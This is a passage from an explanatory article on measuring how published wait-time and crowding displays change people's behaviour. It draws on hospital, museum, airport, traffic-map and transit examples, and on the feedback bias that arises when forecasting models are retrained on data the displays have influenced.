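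Neither method helps if visitors move to the comparison site. Suppose the third museum is across the river from the early one and receives 40 of the 60 people who stay away from the early museum in autumn. Both methods select comparison sites by launch date, without data on where visitors went, so the third museum counts as a clean comparison because it has no display. Both then put the early museum's autumn effect at −100. The estimate for the late museum is also wrong, even though nobody has moved between it and the other two, because it relies on the same contaminated site.

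Both also assume in their standard form that a site keeps its display, but sites sometimes remove theirs. In April 2020 Hamilton Health Sciences took its West End clinic off the city's website because the clinic had become a COVID-19 assessment centre. An analyst can't use the following months as a second no-display period for comparison, because the clinic was no longer treating the same patients.

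An operator who controls the schedule can do much better by randomizing the launch order. The chain with museums in 12 towns could launch displays in three randomly chosen towns a month for four months, a design health researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. Early and late towns then differ only by chance, so the chain doesn't have to defend its launch order against the objection that it started with the most crowded towns. It still needs towns that are far enough apart, and the newer estimators if adoption grows. It should also leave enough time between launches for people to discover the display, or it will measure only the small effect of a display that few people know about yet.

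Canadian hospitals have put live waits online in different years, creating an unplanned staggered rollout. London's website opened in 2009. In July 2012, Healthy Debate (2012) reported that hospitals in Alberta and St. Mary's Hospital in Kitchener, Ontario, were starting to post theirs, and Hamilton followed in 2019. The 2012 article also reported little evidence on whether the information made any difference to patients. Few patients would drive from one of these places to another for a shorter wait, so an analyst with records from all of them could compare cities that had a display with those that did not yet have one.

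The cities' displays differed, though, from a daily average in London to a figure updated every 15 minutes in Hamilton, so a single estimate for all the cities would not measure the effect of any particular display. Hospitals had other reasons to change too, since reducing emergency waits was one of the Ontario government's top two health priorities in 2012. A hospital eager to publish its waits may also have been hiring doctors or opening a clinic for minor injuries. A comparison with cities that launched later would then include the effects of those changes in the website's estimated effect.

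## Rounding, outages and other accidents of display

A website launch gives an analyst only one date to study, and much else may have changed around it. Display quirks can provide thousands of comparisons. If a hospital's website rounds waits into half-hour blocks, it may show 30 minutes when the software predicts 56, and 60 minutes when it predicts 57. The waiting room is practically the same in both cases, but patients see a wait twice as long in the second.

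### Comparing both sides of a threshold

Economists call this design a regression discontinuity, which compares outcomes just below a threshold with outcomes just above it. Suppose again that the museum's screen switches from 800 to 1,000 when the model's internal figure passes 900. Very few Saturdays have a figure close to 900, so the analyst has to include Saturdays further away, and those above 900 would have been busier whatever the screen showed.

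| Internal figures included | Average arrivals below 900 | Average arrivals above 900 | Difference | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 to 950 | 875 | 865 | −10 | 0.05 |
| 880 to 920 | 890 | 850 | −40 | 0.20 |
| 890 to 910 | 895 | 845 | −50 | 0.25 |

A narrow window brings the estimate closer to the true k of 0.3, but leaves little data. If baseline demand averages 800 with a standard deviation of 200, only about two Saturdays a year fall between 890 and 910, compared with about nine between 850 and 950.

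The usual solution is to keep the wider window and fit a separate line on each side:

D = a + β(M − c) + τ × 1[M ≥ c] + γ(M − c) × 1[M ≥ c] + error

Here M is the unrounded internal figure, c is the threshold, and 1[M ≥ c] equals 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. The β and γ terms allow for busier conditions as M rises, so τ is the gap between the two lines at the threshold itself. At the museum, the lower line reaches 900 arrivals there and the upper line starts at 840. Dividing the gap by the jump in the displayed number gives

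k = −τ / (F<sub>above</sub> − F<sub>below</sub>) = 60 / 200 = 0.3

The analyst should then check that arrivals *before* the number appeared show no gap at the threshold, since the display cannot have caused one. The number of slots on each side of the threshold should also be similar. If one side has many more, something may be moving figures across the threshold.

Ride-hailing prices offer a precedent. Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016) explains that Uber rounded a calculated price multiple of 1.249 down to 1.2 but rounded 1.251 up to 1.3, although market conditions were almost identical. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) used such jumps in almost 50 million observations to estimate how demand responds to price. Rounding the multiple changed what riders paid, but showing a patient 60 minutes instead of 30 does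 not lengthen the actual wait, so rounding a wait isolates the response to information.

### Rounded waits in Niagara

In *Who responds to longer wait times?*, Strobel (2024) applied the design to Niagara's three emergency departments and two urgent care centres, which treat milder cases and have no specialists or CT scanners on site. Niagara's display shows 30 minutes for predictions from 30 to 56 minutes, 60 for predictions from 57 to 86, and so on up to 300, rather than rounding to the nearest half-hour. This creates nine thresholds. The working paper compares predictions up to three minutes above each threshold with those up to three minutes below it, using records from October 2017 to November 2019.

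A patient who sees the number at noon may not arrive until one o'clock, so a single comparison would miss part of the response. Strobel used local projections, a method from macroeconomics that estimates the effect separately for each later point in time. He ran 36 regressions, one for every five minutes up to three hours:

W<sub>i,t+h</sub> = ψ<sub>h</sub>X<sub>i,t</sub> + controls + error

W is the number of patients waiting at site i, h five-minute steps after time t. X is 1 if the site's prediction at time t was just above a threshold and 0 if it was just below. Each ψ<sub>h</sub> is the difference in the number of patients waiting after h steps, and the 36 estimates together show how the response develops without assuming a particular curve. The controls include a constant for each site and each threshold. They also include the number of patients waiting over the previous 70 minutes,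 which should account for most of the small difference in crowding between, say, predictions of 55 and 58 minutes.

In the published abstract, a 30-minute increase in the displayed wait led to 15% fewer waiting patients at urgent care centres and 2% fewer at emergency departments within three hours. In the working paper, the response levelled off after about 90 minutes, which is plausible in a region where every site is within an hour's drive. By three hours, urgent care centres had 0.4 fewer patients waiting and emergency departments had 0.1 fewer. The emergency department result is weak because, when cases were split by urgency, most of the declines were not statistically significant.

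These percentages describe the queue, whereas *Do Patients Respond to Posted Emergency Department Wait Times*, the study of Hamilton's website launch, counted arrivals, so its 10% is not comparable with Niagara's 15%. A small fall in arrivals can shorten a queue a lot, because the patients who still come also wait less. Under the standard queueing formula, if a doctor can see 12 patients an hour, cutting arrivals by 3%, from 9 to 8.7 an hour, eventually reduces the number waiting by 15%. Niagara also shows the predictions on screens in its waiting rooms, so some of the missing patients may have arrived, seen the longer wait and left.

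However, the estimates may understate the effect of a lasting increase. A site just below a threshold at noon may be above it six minutes later, when the software makes its next prediction. Patients who check at different times then see the same number for both groups of sites, which shrinks the difference between the groups in what people have seen.

### Which patients stayed away

Nurses in Ontario's emergency departments give every arriving patient a computerised urgency score, from 1 for someone who needs resuscitation to 5 for a non-urgent complaint. Because they do this before anyone decides on treatment, researchers can use the scores to check whether a longer displayed wait changes the mix of patients.

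When the display at urgent care centres showed an extra half-hour of waiting, the number of waiting patients 90 minutes later was 7.5% lower among those with an urgency score of 3, 19.7% lower for a score of 4 and 25% lower for a score of 5. The numbers in the two most urgent groups did not change significantly. This supports the view that patients can judge roughly how ill they are, and that a display can reduce crowding without keeping the sickest away.

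The exception was at very high displayed waits. Strobel expressed the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in waiting patients divided by the percentage change in the displayed wait:

elasticity = (ψ<sub>h</sub> / average number waiting) / (30 / displayed wait)

Both averages come from sites just below the threshold. For most displayed waits, the elasticity was between −0.1 and −0.2. At 240 minutes, it was −0.5 for patients with scores of 3 to 5 and −2 for those with scores of 1 or 2. An increase from 240 to 270 minutes is 12.5%, so an elasticity of −2 implies about 25% fewer of the most urgent patients in the waiting room. Strobel concludes that hiding very long waits might be justified if patients who stay away misjudge their own condition. He had no data on deaths or other health outcomes, and could not tell whether the patients who stayed away went to a family doctor or to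 a hospital outside the region.

The finding rests on only 895 predictions near the threshold between 240 and 270 minutes, compared with 8,924 near the one between 90 and 120. Strobel estimated elasticities at eight thresholds and three delays, and with that many estimates, some will be large by chance. At the highest threshold, between 270 and 300 minutes, the number of waiting patients *rose*. He suspects that in such chaotic conditions nurses fall behind with triage, so patients appear in the records late, and he leaves this threshold out of the elasticities. Late records could also distort the count at 240 minutes. The result is a good reason to monitor the most urgent patients when posted waits are very long, but it doesn't establish that the display kept them away.

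A second surprising result came from the lowest threshold, where showing 60 minutes instead of 30 led to about one fewer waiting patient. Sites near that threshold had only 1.2 patients waiting on average, which makes such a large effect hard to believe. The predictions there also failed the check for pile-ups, with 5,089 just above the threshold and 852 just below it.

### Pile-ups and inflated waits

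Niagara's algorithm tended to predict waits at or just above round numbers such as 60 and 90 minutes. The company that built it told Strobel it had not known about this. He used the three-minute windows to limit the problem, but they did not remove the imbalance at the lower thresholds. If the algorithm favours 60 minutes only in certain conditions, such as quiet nights, sites above and below the threshold differ in more than the displayed wait.

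Staff could also move predictions over a threshold. Those in a busy department have a motive to make the wait look longer, because patients may then go elsewhere. In an earlier conference abstract, *A novel way of hiding beds* (2020), Strobel explains that staff could do this by leaving discharged patients in the electronic records that feed the algorithm. The software would count them as still present and predict a longer wait.

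One researcher compared the patient counts on an Ontario hospital system's public website with administrative records of when physicians discharged each patient. The website overcounted patients more often than it undercounted them. Its errors grew when departments became crowded and persisted for a while after the crowding eased. Deliberate manipulation could produce this pattern, but so could overworked staff updating the records late. His abstract describes the evidence only as suggestive.

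Late record-keeping alone would not ruin a comparison around a threshold, because a prediction inflated by ten minutes could land on either side. The comparison is at greater risk if staff know the threshold and add just enough patients to cross it. Departments just above the threshold would then be those whose staff most wanted to turn patients away, and they may have had shorter queues later because staff worked faster or sent people to other clinics.

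Hospital staff react to thresholds that matter to them. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied an English policy that put strong pressure on emergency departments to treat patients within four hours. They looked for bunching of waits around the four-hour mark and estimated that the policy shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes but distorted some medical decisions. If a hospital has a four-hour target and the wait shown on its website switches from 210 to 240 minutes near that point, a comparison across that switch measures the staff's response as well as the patients'.

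Users who consult several sources also weaken the comparison. Someone who sees 60 minutes on the official website and 45 on an independent one may settle on a number in between. An extra 30 minutes on the official display then changes that person's expectations by less than 30 minutes. The estimate still describes the official display's effect in a town with other sources, but it may be too low for a town without them.

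A threshold estimate also applies only near its threshold. The estimates from Niagara's nine thresholds cover a wide range, but they don't measure responses to changes below 57 minutes, because the website never shows less than 30. They also compare one displayed number with another, so they don't measure what would happen if Niagara switched the website off.

### Blank and frozen screens

A breakdown can supply that missing comparison. It resembles an "off" period in a switchback experiment, except that nobody randomized its timing. As with any comparison against no display, calculating k from the difference in arrivals requires knowing R, the attendance that users already expected.

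A frozen screen can avoid that problem. Suppose the museum's display gets stuck on 600 while its internal model correctly predicts 1,000. Arrivals are 1,060 instead of the 940 that a working display would have brought. The difference of 120, divided by the gap of 400 between the two numbers, gives k = 0.3 without needing R. This works only if users don't know the screen has frozen. If the museum puts up a warning, they will fall back on their own expectations or look elsewhere, and the frozen screen will have much the same effect as a blank one.

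A single outage counts as only one slot, however many people it affects, so an analyst needs many outages, or one that affects many separate sites.

No published study appears to have used an outage of a crowd or wait-time display to measure the public's response. The closest example again comes from Uber, whose system for raising prices at busy times failed on New Year's Eve 2014. The failure lasted 26 minutes, according to Business Insider's *These elegant charts show why Uber's hated surge pricing*. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, in *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, report that estimated pick-up times rose to eight minutes and 25% of requests went unfulfilled. They contrast this with the end of a sold-out concert in New York, when the system was working and the average wait was 2.6 minutes.

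New Year's Eve and a concert differ in many ways besides the pricing system, so comparing them cannot show how much of the longer wait the failure caused. Comparing waits just before and just after the failure began would be more convincing, although demand also changes quickly after midnight on New Year's Eve. The failure also removed an actual price, which directly deters riders and attracts drivers in a way that a crowd display does not.

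### When the display fails because the place is full

Crowding can itself cause an outage. Suppose the museum's website crashes only on its busiest Saturdays, because too many people are looking at it. The baseline on those days is 1,200, and all 1,200 come. An analyst who compares them with ordinary Saturdays, when the display works and 940 people come, would conclude that the display keeps 260 people away, although a working display showing 1,200 would have kept away only 120.

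In early 2026, a funding lapse at the US Department of Homeland Security caused long queues at airport security and an outage in the official wait times. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, normally publishes waits on its website and in an app. According to Fox News, both stopped updating on 17 February because the agency had furloughed the staff who ran them. KSAT's *Where to find airport security wait times while TSA app is down* (2026) reports that thousands of security officers were calling in sick, more than 450 had quit, and lines at some airports were up to six hours long. The TSA's deputy administrator told Congress in March that waits were the longest in the agency's 24-year history (Michigan Public, *Travelers are facing the longest TSA wait times in history*, 2026).

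Having fewer officers explains the record queues after 17 February far better than switching off the display does, although a simple comparison of waits before and after that date would suggest that the switch-off caused them. Comparing airports with each other would not help much. San Antonio's airport still published its own waits, which were between 10 and 20 minutes on the day of KSAT's report, while some other airports published none. AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites a *New York Times* report that some airports removed estimates from their websites as lines grew on 23 March. An analyst who didn't know this would find long queues at airports without a display and wrongly credit the display for shorter queues elsewhere.

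Travellers could still get some information during the outage. The TSA's website and app carried warnings that they were out of date, and experts told people to check airports' own websites and social media. WABE's *How to monitor airport security lines at US airports* adds that independent websites might also be out of date if they relied on public data. Some travellers therefore had live wait times, some had old ones and others had none. One Houston airport urged passengers to arrive four to five hours before their flights. Passengers are also more likely to come earlier than to stay away, so the total number of arrivals would be the wrong outcome to study.

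### Faults in traffic maps

Software faults are more promising when they are unrelated to how busy the roads are. Google (2026) logged a failure of its live traffic data from 22:38 on Sunday 26 July to 08:01 on Monday, Pacific time. In Berlin, the failure lasted from 07:38 to 17:01 on Monday, most of a working day. An analyst with road sensor data could compare traffic in many cities that Monday with traffic on other Mondays in July.

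But the analyst would have to know what had failed. Google's log for the mapping services it provides to software developers lists live traffic as unavailable both for calculating directions and for colouring the map. Android Authority's *It's not just you* (2026) reports that the Google Maps app lost only the coloured lines and could still calculate routes. Both may be right, since they describe different products. If the app's route calculations did still work, drivers who followed its directions would still have avoided traffic jams, and a finding of "no effect" would show only that the colours added little to the directions.

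Some faults affect only some users, so unaffected users on the same roads can serve as a comparison group. 9to5Google's *Google Maps bug won't show traffic data on Android Auto and more* describes a later fault that particularly affected drivers using the app on their car's screen. These drivers may differ from those who use the app on a phone, so an analyst should compare how each group's routes changed when the fault began. This would measure the effect on individual drivers but not on the road as a whole, because both groups drive in the same traffic.

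A fault can also show people false information that no operator would display as an experiment. On 29 May 2025, Google Maps wrongly marked many German motorways as closed for around two hours. TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* reports large jams on smaller roads as drivers left the motorways, while Apple Maps and Waze showed that motorway traffic was moving freely. This is strong evidence that drivers act on what a map shows, but "closed" is a more drastic message than "busy", so the episode can't be converted into a value of k. That day was also Ascension Day, a public holiday in Germany, so an analyst would need traffic counts from other holidays to separate jams caused by the false closures from ordinary holiday traffic.

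## Separating how many users look from how strongly they react

An operator can learn from randomised forecasts, a rounding threshold or a frozen screen that k is 0.3. But k is the product of s and b, so very different pairs of values can give the same k. At the museum, 20% of prospective visitors use the display and b is 1.5, but k would also be 0.3 if 60% used it and b were 0.5.

| | Few users, strong reactions | Many users, weak reactions |
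|---|---|---|
| Adoption share (s) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Per-user sensitivity (b) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggregate response (k) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Arrivals today when the display shows 1,000 | 940 | 940 |
| Arrivals if everybody used the display | 700 | 900 |

A museum about to advertise its app needs to know which column describes it. In the first, full adoption would lead 300 people to stay away on a Saturday like this one, and in the second only 100. If the response is linear, attendance figures can't show which column is right, because the equation for arrivals contains only the product of s and b. The analyst also needs records of individual people's choices and a model of how they choose.

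### A model of choosing between sites

The usual starting point is the conditional logit model, which describes how somebody picks one option from several. For a patient choosing an emergency department, the appeal of department j might be

V<sub>j</sub> = a<sub>j</sub> − γL<sub>j</sub> − βW<sub>j</sub>

where L is the distance in kilometres, W is the displayed wait in hours, and a covers everything permanent about the department, such as its reputation. The weights γ and β show how much patients dislike travelling and waiting. Their ratio, β/γ, is the number of extra kilometres a patient would travel to save an hour. The model adds a random term for whatever the analyst can't see, and a standard assumption about its distribution gives the probability of choosing department j:

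P<sub>j</sub> = exp(V<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(V<sub>m</sub>)

The sum runs over all the departments the patient could choose.

This version gives every patient the same β. When Park and colleagues fitted it to semi-urgent walk-in patients in the preprint of their Hong Kong study, β was 0.027 and γ was 0.380, which implies that a patient would travel about 70 metres further to save an hour of waiting. Hardly anyone weighs waiting against distance that way, so it is more plausible that most patients never consider the displayed wait and a few care about it a lot.

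A latent-class model allows for both groups. It has one class of patients who use the display, with a β for the analyst to estimate, and another who ignore it, with β fixed at zero. "Latent" means that the records don't show who belongs to which class. The likelihood of one patient's choices is therefore an average over the two possibilities:

likelihood<sub>n</sub> = s × Π<sub>t</sub> P<sub>nt</sub>(β) + (1 − s) × Π<sub>t</sub> P<sub>nt</sub>(0)

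Here P<sub>nt</sub>(β) is the probability that the logit formula assigns to the department that patient n chose on visit t, and Π multiplies these probabilities over all her visits. The analyst adds up the logarithms of the likelihoods for all patients and searches for the values of s, β and the other weights that maximize the total. In the Hong Kong model, s also varies with a patient's age and region, through a second logit formula.

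The preprint's estimates for semi-urgent patients are 3.1% for s, 1.814 for β and 0.396 for γ. To see how the two classes behave, suppose that two departments are equally good but one is 5.1 kilometres further away, which is the average gap between a patient's nearest and second-nearest department.

| Extra wait displayed at the nearer department | Users who choose it | Non-users who choose it | All patients who choose it |
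|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88% | 88% | 88.3% |
| 1 hour | 55% | 88% | 87.3% |
| 2 hours | 17% | 88% | 86.1% |
| 3 hours | 3% | 88% | 85.6% |

An extra hour on the display moves a third of the users but only about ten in every thousand patients. In the notation of the museum example, with 1,000 patients and that extra hour, b is about 332 patients per hour, s is 0.031, and k is about 10.

### What separates the two numbers

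Repeated choices by the same person are the best evidence. Suppose the museum can recognise its 1,000 prospective visitors by their membership cards, and that two Saturdays have the same conditions and the same forecast of 1,000. Sixty people stay away each time. If there are 200 users, each with a 30% chance of staying away, about 18 of them will miss both Saturdays. If there are 600 users, each with a 10% chance, only about six will. The analyst can therefore estimate the number of users from the overlap, since 60 × 60 / 18 = 200 and 60 × 60 / 6 = 600. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

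The calculation assumes that users are equally sensitive to the forecast and that each one makes a new decision every week. A member who missed both Saturdays because she was abroad adds to the overlap, which makes users seem fewer and more responsive than they are. A good test therefore also needs Saturdays with different forecasts, to check that the same people come when the display shows a low number.

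The second kind of evidence is the point at which the response flattens. In the table of hospital choices, the nearer department can lose at most about 2.7% of all patients, because at that point every user has gone elsewhere. A class of users twice as large but less sensitive, with β at 1.09, would produce the same loss after one extra hour. After three, the loss would be 4.1 percentage points instead of 2.6, because many of these users would not yet have switched after the first hour. Small gaps in the displayed wait can therefore be used to estimate little more than the product of share and sensitivity, and large gaps are needed to separate the two.

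This second source depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The logit formula assumes a particular bend, which the analyst uses to estimate how many users there are. If patients mind the fourth hour of waiting more than the second, an analyst using the standard formula could mistake the continued response of a small class for that of a larger one. Park and colleagues checked for this by letting the effect of waiting change in steps. They found a roughly straight line, with some steepening after three hours among the least urgent patients. This supports treating the effect of waiting as roughly linear, but the random term, which also shapes the curve, remains an assumption.

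Hong Kong's records contain fewer repeat visits than their size suggests. The main model treats each level of urgency separately, and the semi-urgent group has 912,436 visits by 648,060 patients, so at least 59% of those patients appear only once. For the urgent and non-urgent groups, the figure is at least three quarters. A single visit can't show whether a patient follows the display consistently, so for most patients, separating s from β depends on the shape of the curve and on differences between age groups and districts.

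### What Hong Kong's hospital records show

The Hong Kong data initially included more than two million emergency visits in 2019. Park and colleagues excluded ambulance patients, the two most urgent categories and anyone who went to a department outside the five nearest to home, which left 1.3 million visits to 17 departments. About three quarters of these were to the patient's nearest department. The records gave each patient's home district but not where the trip began, so the researchers measured distances from the centre of the district. They also assumed that patients had seen the wait displayed two updates before they registered, so someone who registered at 13:47 was matched with the figure from 13:15.

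Park and colleagues report in the published version that the sensitive 3.1% of patients would travel 4.8 kilometres further to save an hour. The preprint gave 2.5% and 6.8 kilometres. An abstract they marked as accepted by the journal still has the earlier figures, so the estimates seem to have changed late.

Part of the change in distance may come from averaging. The preprint's 6.8 kilometres is the unweighted average of three figures, one for each level of urgency. The figure for urgent patients is by far the largest, but they made only about 8% of the visits by sensitive patients. Weighting each figure by its group's share of those visits gives about 5.1 kilometres, which is much closer to the published result.

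The differences by urgency are less certain. The preprint contains two versions of the model, one that fits each urgency level separately and one that pools the levels and keeps each patient in the same class across them.

| Urgency | Sensitive share, separate models | Extra km to save an hour, separate models | Sensitive share, pooled model | Extra km to save an hour, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
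| Urgent | 0.8% | 12.3 | 3.4% | 1.9 |
| Semi-urgent | 3.1% | 4.6 | 3.4% | 4.4 |
| Non-urgent | 4.8% | 3.5 | 3.4% | 4.5 |

In the separate models, urgent patients rarely use the display, but those who do respond most strongly, whereas in the pooled model they respond least. Park and colleagues describe their results as robust to pooling, and the published version keeps the claim that sensitive urgent patients are the most averse to waiting. The two models give similar estimates for semi-urgent patients, who make up most of the data, but their estimates for urgent patients differ by a factor of six. The standard error in the separate model implies a range of only about 11 to 13 kilometres for urgent patients, but it doesn't include the much larger uncertainty from the choice of model.

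In the non-urgent row, pooling cuts the share by 29% and raises the distance by 29%, so their product falls by only 9%. The data determine roughly how much non-urgent patients respond in total, but how that response divides between share and distance depends on the assumption about class membership.

There are other reasons to doubt the 12.3-kilometre estimate. Urgent patients waited only 26 minutes on average because doctors see them first, whereas the website shows the 95th percentile for all patients, so choosing a department with a displayed wait an hour shorter would seldom save an urgent patient an hour. The displayed wait may have misled some of them, in which case a strong response reflects confusion rather than a greater dislike of waiting. The estimate was also about twice as high on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. (15.1 kilometres) as on weekday evenings and nights (7.4 kilometres),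 although daytime traffic should make long journeys less attractive. Many people are at work during the day, so distances measured from home may be wrong.

When Park and colleagues allowed a third class, they found that about half a percent of patients would apparently travel 20 to 24 kilometres to save an hour. The total share of sensitive patients also rose, to 5.8% among non-urgent patients. Using a mixed logit, which lets sensitivity vary continuously from person to person instead of by class, they confirmed that sensitivity varies within the semi-urgent and non-urgent groups but detected no variation among urgent patients.

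In all these versions, only a few percent of walk-in patients respond to the display. Two patterns also support the idea that the sensitive class consists of people who look at the display. Patients in their twenties and thirties were generally the most likely to belong to this class, as one would expect for a website and an app. Ambulance patients, who don't choose their hospital, showed no detectable response.

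The model can still misclassify people. A patient who knows from experience that one hospital is quiet on Sunday mornings may choose it without seeing the website, and her choices will look like those of a user. The model also misses users who saw a long wait and stayed home, because it assumes that everyone who needs emergency care goes to some department. These users could account for a large part of k for minor complaints.

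### Route choices in a transit app

The Hong Kong researchers had to infer who used the display. App records avoid that problem because they cover only people who use the app. Kapatsila, Bahamonde-Birke and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of crowding level information provision on the revealed route choice*, studied riders in Metro Vancouver who chose routes in the navigation app Transit. The app showed an expected crowding level, based on past ridership, beside each suggested route.

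In a mixed logit model, riders were less likely to choose a route the more crowded it was. On light rail and rapid buses, a minute in a crowded vehicle counted as much as 2.23 minutes in an uncrowded one. On regular buses, a crowded trip counted as almost six minutes longer than an uncrowded one.

These estimates measure sensitivity among people who looked, so they are closer to b than to k. To predict the effect on a bus line, the operator would still need to know what share of the line's passengers choose routes in the app. Those who do may also differ from other passengers, since regular commuters already know the way.

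The estimates also don't isolate the effect of the display. Every route in the comparison came with a crowding level, so no group of riders chose without one. A rider who takes the same line every week may avoid it because she remembers standing, and the app's historical figure will match her memory. Kapatsila and colleagues take the similarity between their results and those from smart-card records as support for the estimates. But if passengers in general avoid crowding about as much as app users do, the app may add little to what riders already know.

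### When the choices make the crowd

Both models treat the displayed number as a fixed attribute of each option. This is a serious problem for commuter trains, because passengers' choices create the crowding, just as arrivals lengthen a hospital's wait. Trains that arrive at convenient times are also the fullest, so the models can wrongly estimate that crowding doesn't deter passengers, or even that it attracts them.

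Fujishima and Matsumoto (2026), in *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding*, deal with this by solving for choices and crowding together. They used a 2015 survey of 2,740 commuters on the Seibu Shinjuku Line into central Tokyo, weighted to represent 140,473 people, who could choose among up to 89 morning trains. In simplified form, the cost of a train is

cost = δ × travel minutes + λ × travel minutes × crowding rate + β<sub>E</sub> × minutes early + β<sub>L</sub> × minutes late

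The crowding rate is the number of passengers divided by the train's official capacity, including standing room, and it depends on what everybody else chooses. "Early" and "late" are relative to commuters' preferred arrival times, which the researchers calculated from reported working hours and an assumed 15-minute margin.

The calculation is manageable because this is a potential game. A single function, the potential, goes up whenever any commuter switches to a train that costs her less, so the researchers can find the equilibrium by looking for the function's highest point. They add a term for randomness in people's choices and call the result Φ. The log-likelihood is then proportional to

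Φ(observed passengers on each train) − highest possible value of Φ

The difference is zero if the observed pattern exactly matches the model's prediction, and negative otherwise. For each trial set of weights, the computer recalculates the predicted crowd on each train, accounting for how passengers affect one another.

In the main results, commuters treated arriving a minute early as equivalent to 0.39 minutes of travel, and arriving a minute late as equivalent to 0.49. Crowding on a train at 100% of capacity added the equivalent of only 0.04 minutes to each minute on board. For a 30-minute journey, moving from a train at 200% to one at 100% would therefore save the equivalent of 1.2 minutes, enough to make up for arriving about three minutes earlier. Few commuters would therefore switch to a much emptier train a quarter of an hour earlier, even if a display pointed it out.

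The crowding estimate is fragile, however. When the researchers let desired arrival times vary with people's working hours, it fell to zero or nearly zero in three of four versions. They also had to use reported times to infer which train each person took, and some of the crowding rates this produced exceeded 300%, which they attribute to matching errors. Other studies find much larger effects. On the Beijing subway, for example, riders weighed each minute of crowded travel as if it were 0.27 to 0.54 minutes longer, although studies measure crowding differently.

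A low estimate of sensitivity to crowding can also result from few passengers knowing which trains are crowded. Fujishima and Matsumoto assume that commuters know how crowded every train is, and they did not study a display. A commuter who hates crowds but doesn't know that the 7:40 is half empty will behave like one who doesn't mind standing. If only a tenth of passengers knew about the emptier trains, an analyst using this model could wrongly conclude that the rest didn't mind crowds. Sensitivity among informed passengers would then be higher than 0.04, and a display might achieve more than the estimate suggests. Fujishima and Matsumoto suggest incomplete information as a topic for future work, partly because it would allow them to study real-time crowding displays.

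### Counting users directly

Operators can also try to measure the share without a choice model, and page views are the cheapest source. Based on page views, an estimated 10% to 20% of patients in London, Ontario, used the wait-time website, several times the share in Hong Kong. The two figures come from different cities and displays. They also measure different things, since a patient who looks at the website may go to the nearest hospital whatever the wait.

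App logs are better because they can link people to the forecast they saw and sometimes to what they did next. But someone who closes the app after seeing a long wait may have stayed home or gone without using the app for directions. A survey at the door can record whether people checked the display before setting out, but it misses everyone who checked and stayed away. Those are the people the operator wants to count, so the survey will underestimate the share who checked unless it also reaches people who didn't come.

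The model in the preprint by Park and colleagues can't separate patients who have never heard of the website from those who check it but ignore it, because it puts both in the insensitive class. The researchers suggest linking visit records to surveys of patients' awareness. That would show whether Hong Kong should advertise its website or first make the numbers on it more useful.

An operator can combine a direct count with an experiment, provided both refer to the same group. Suppose the museum's randomised forecasts give k = 0.3, and its app logs show that 400 of the 1,000 prospective visitors look at the forecast, but only 200 of those 400 are open to changing their plans. The museum can correctly describe the response either as 200 persuadable users with b at 1.5 or as 400 people who look, with an average sensitivity of 0.75. It would be wrong to take 1.5 from the first description and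 assume that advertising will raise the share of persuadable users to 100%. If everybody looked and half were still unwilling to change their plans, k would be 0.75, and a forecast of 1,000 would bring 850 people, not 700.

Even that prediction assumes that new users react as strongly as the enthusiasts who found the forecast by themselves. If the first 200 users have a sensitivity of 1.5 but the next 200 only 0.5, doubling the share raises k from 0.3 to 0.4 instead of 0.6. To measure the newcomers' response, researchers can offer the forecast at random to people who don't yet use it, as in the email trial with museum members.

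## How responses to old forecasts enter the training data

Operators refit their forecasting models to keep up with new exhibitions, prices and habits. Cheng and colleagues note that digital platforms may do this daily or even hourly. Once an operator starts displaying forecasts, the new attendance figures include visitors' reactions to those forecasts. An operator who trains a model on these figures will mistake part of that reaction for a change in demand.

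### Five rounds at the museum

Suppose the museum trained its model before it began displaying forecasts. For a slot with baseline demand of 1,000, the museum displays a forecast of 1,000 and, as before, 940 people come. It then refits the model on its latest records for such slots. The new forecast is 940, and this time 958 people come.

| Round | Displayed forecast | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 940 |
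| 2 | 940 | 958 |
| 3 | 958 | 953 |
| 4 | 953 | 954 |
| 5 | 954 | 954 |

The model has settled on a self-consistent forecast. Setting arrivals equal to the forecast in the museum's equation gives the same number directly:

F = (D0 + kR) / (1 + k) = (1,000 + 0.3 × 800) / 1.3 = 954

Refitting does not always settle like this, but it does when the response is as weak as the museum's.

The forecast of 954 is correct when the museum displays it for a slot, the display can influence 20% of prospective visitors, and users would otherwise expect 800. But the training data contain only the date, weather and attendance, so staff will probably read 954 as the demand for the slot.

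Suppose the museum then removes the display. All 1,000 people come, and the forecast staff used for planning is 46 too low. If an advertising campaign instead doubles the adoption share to 0.4, and the new users are as sensitive as the old ones, k rises to 0.6. Displaying 954 now keeps 92 people away, so 908 come and the forecast is 46 too high. The errors are the same size because the forecast allows for 46 people staying away, and removing the display brings those 46 back, while doubling the share keeps another 46 away.

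The same refitting changes the forecasts for other Saturdays.

| Baseline demand | Settled forecast | Arrivals without the display | Arrivals with twice the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 492 | 400 | 585 |
| 600 | 646 | 600 | 692 |
| 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 954 | 1,000 | 908 |
| 1,200 | 1,108 | 1,200 | 1,015 |

Baseline demand ranges from 400 to 1,200, but the settled forecasts range only from 492 to 1,108. The refitted model therefore underestimates the effect of everything that makes one Saturday busier than another. If a school holiday adds 200 people to baseline demand, the model estimates the increase at only 154.

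### Why accuracy checks miss the error

As long as the display and the adoption share stay the same, the settled forecast is right on average in every row of the table, so measuring accuracy during that time doesn't reveal either error. Even after the share doubles, the average error over all Saturdays may not reveal a problem, because forecasts that are too high on busy days cancel out forecasts that are too low on quiet ones. The museum therefore has to check busy and quiet days separately.

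Collecting more data doesn't bring the estimate closer to 1,000. If attendance varies around its expected level with a standard deviation of 80, the average of 16 slots has a standard error of 20 and the average of 1,600 slots has a standard error of 2, but both averages are centred on 954. If the museum trains on all its records, more data makes the forecast worse, because slots from before the display make up a shrinking share of the total and the forecast drifts from 1,000 towards 954.

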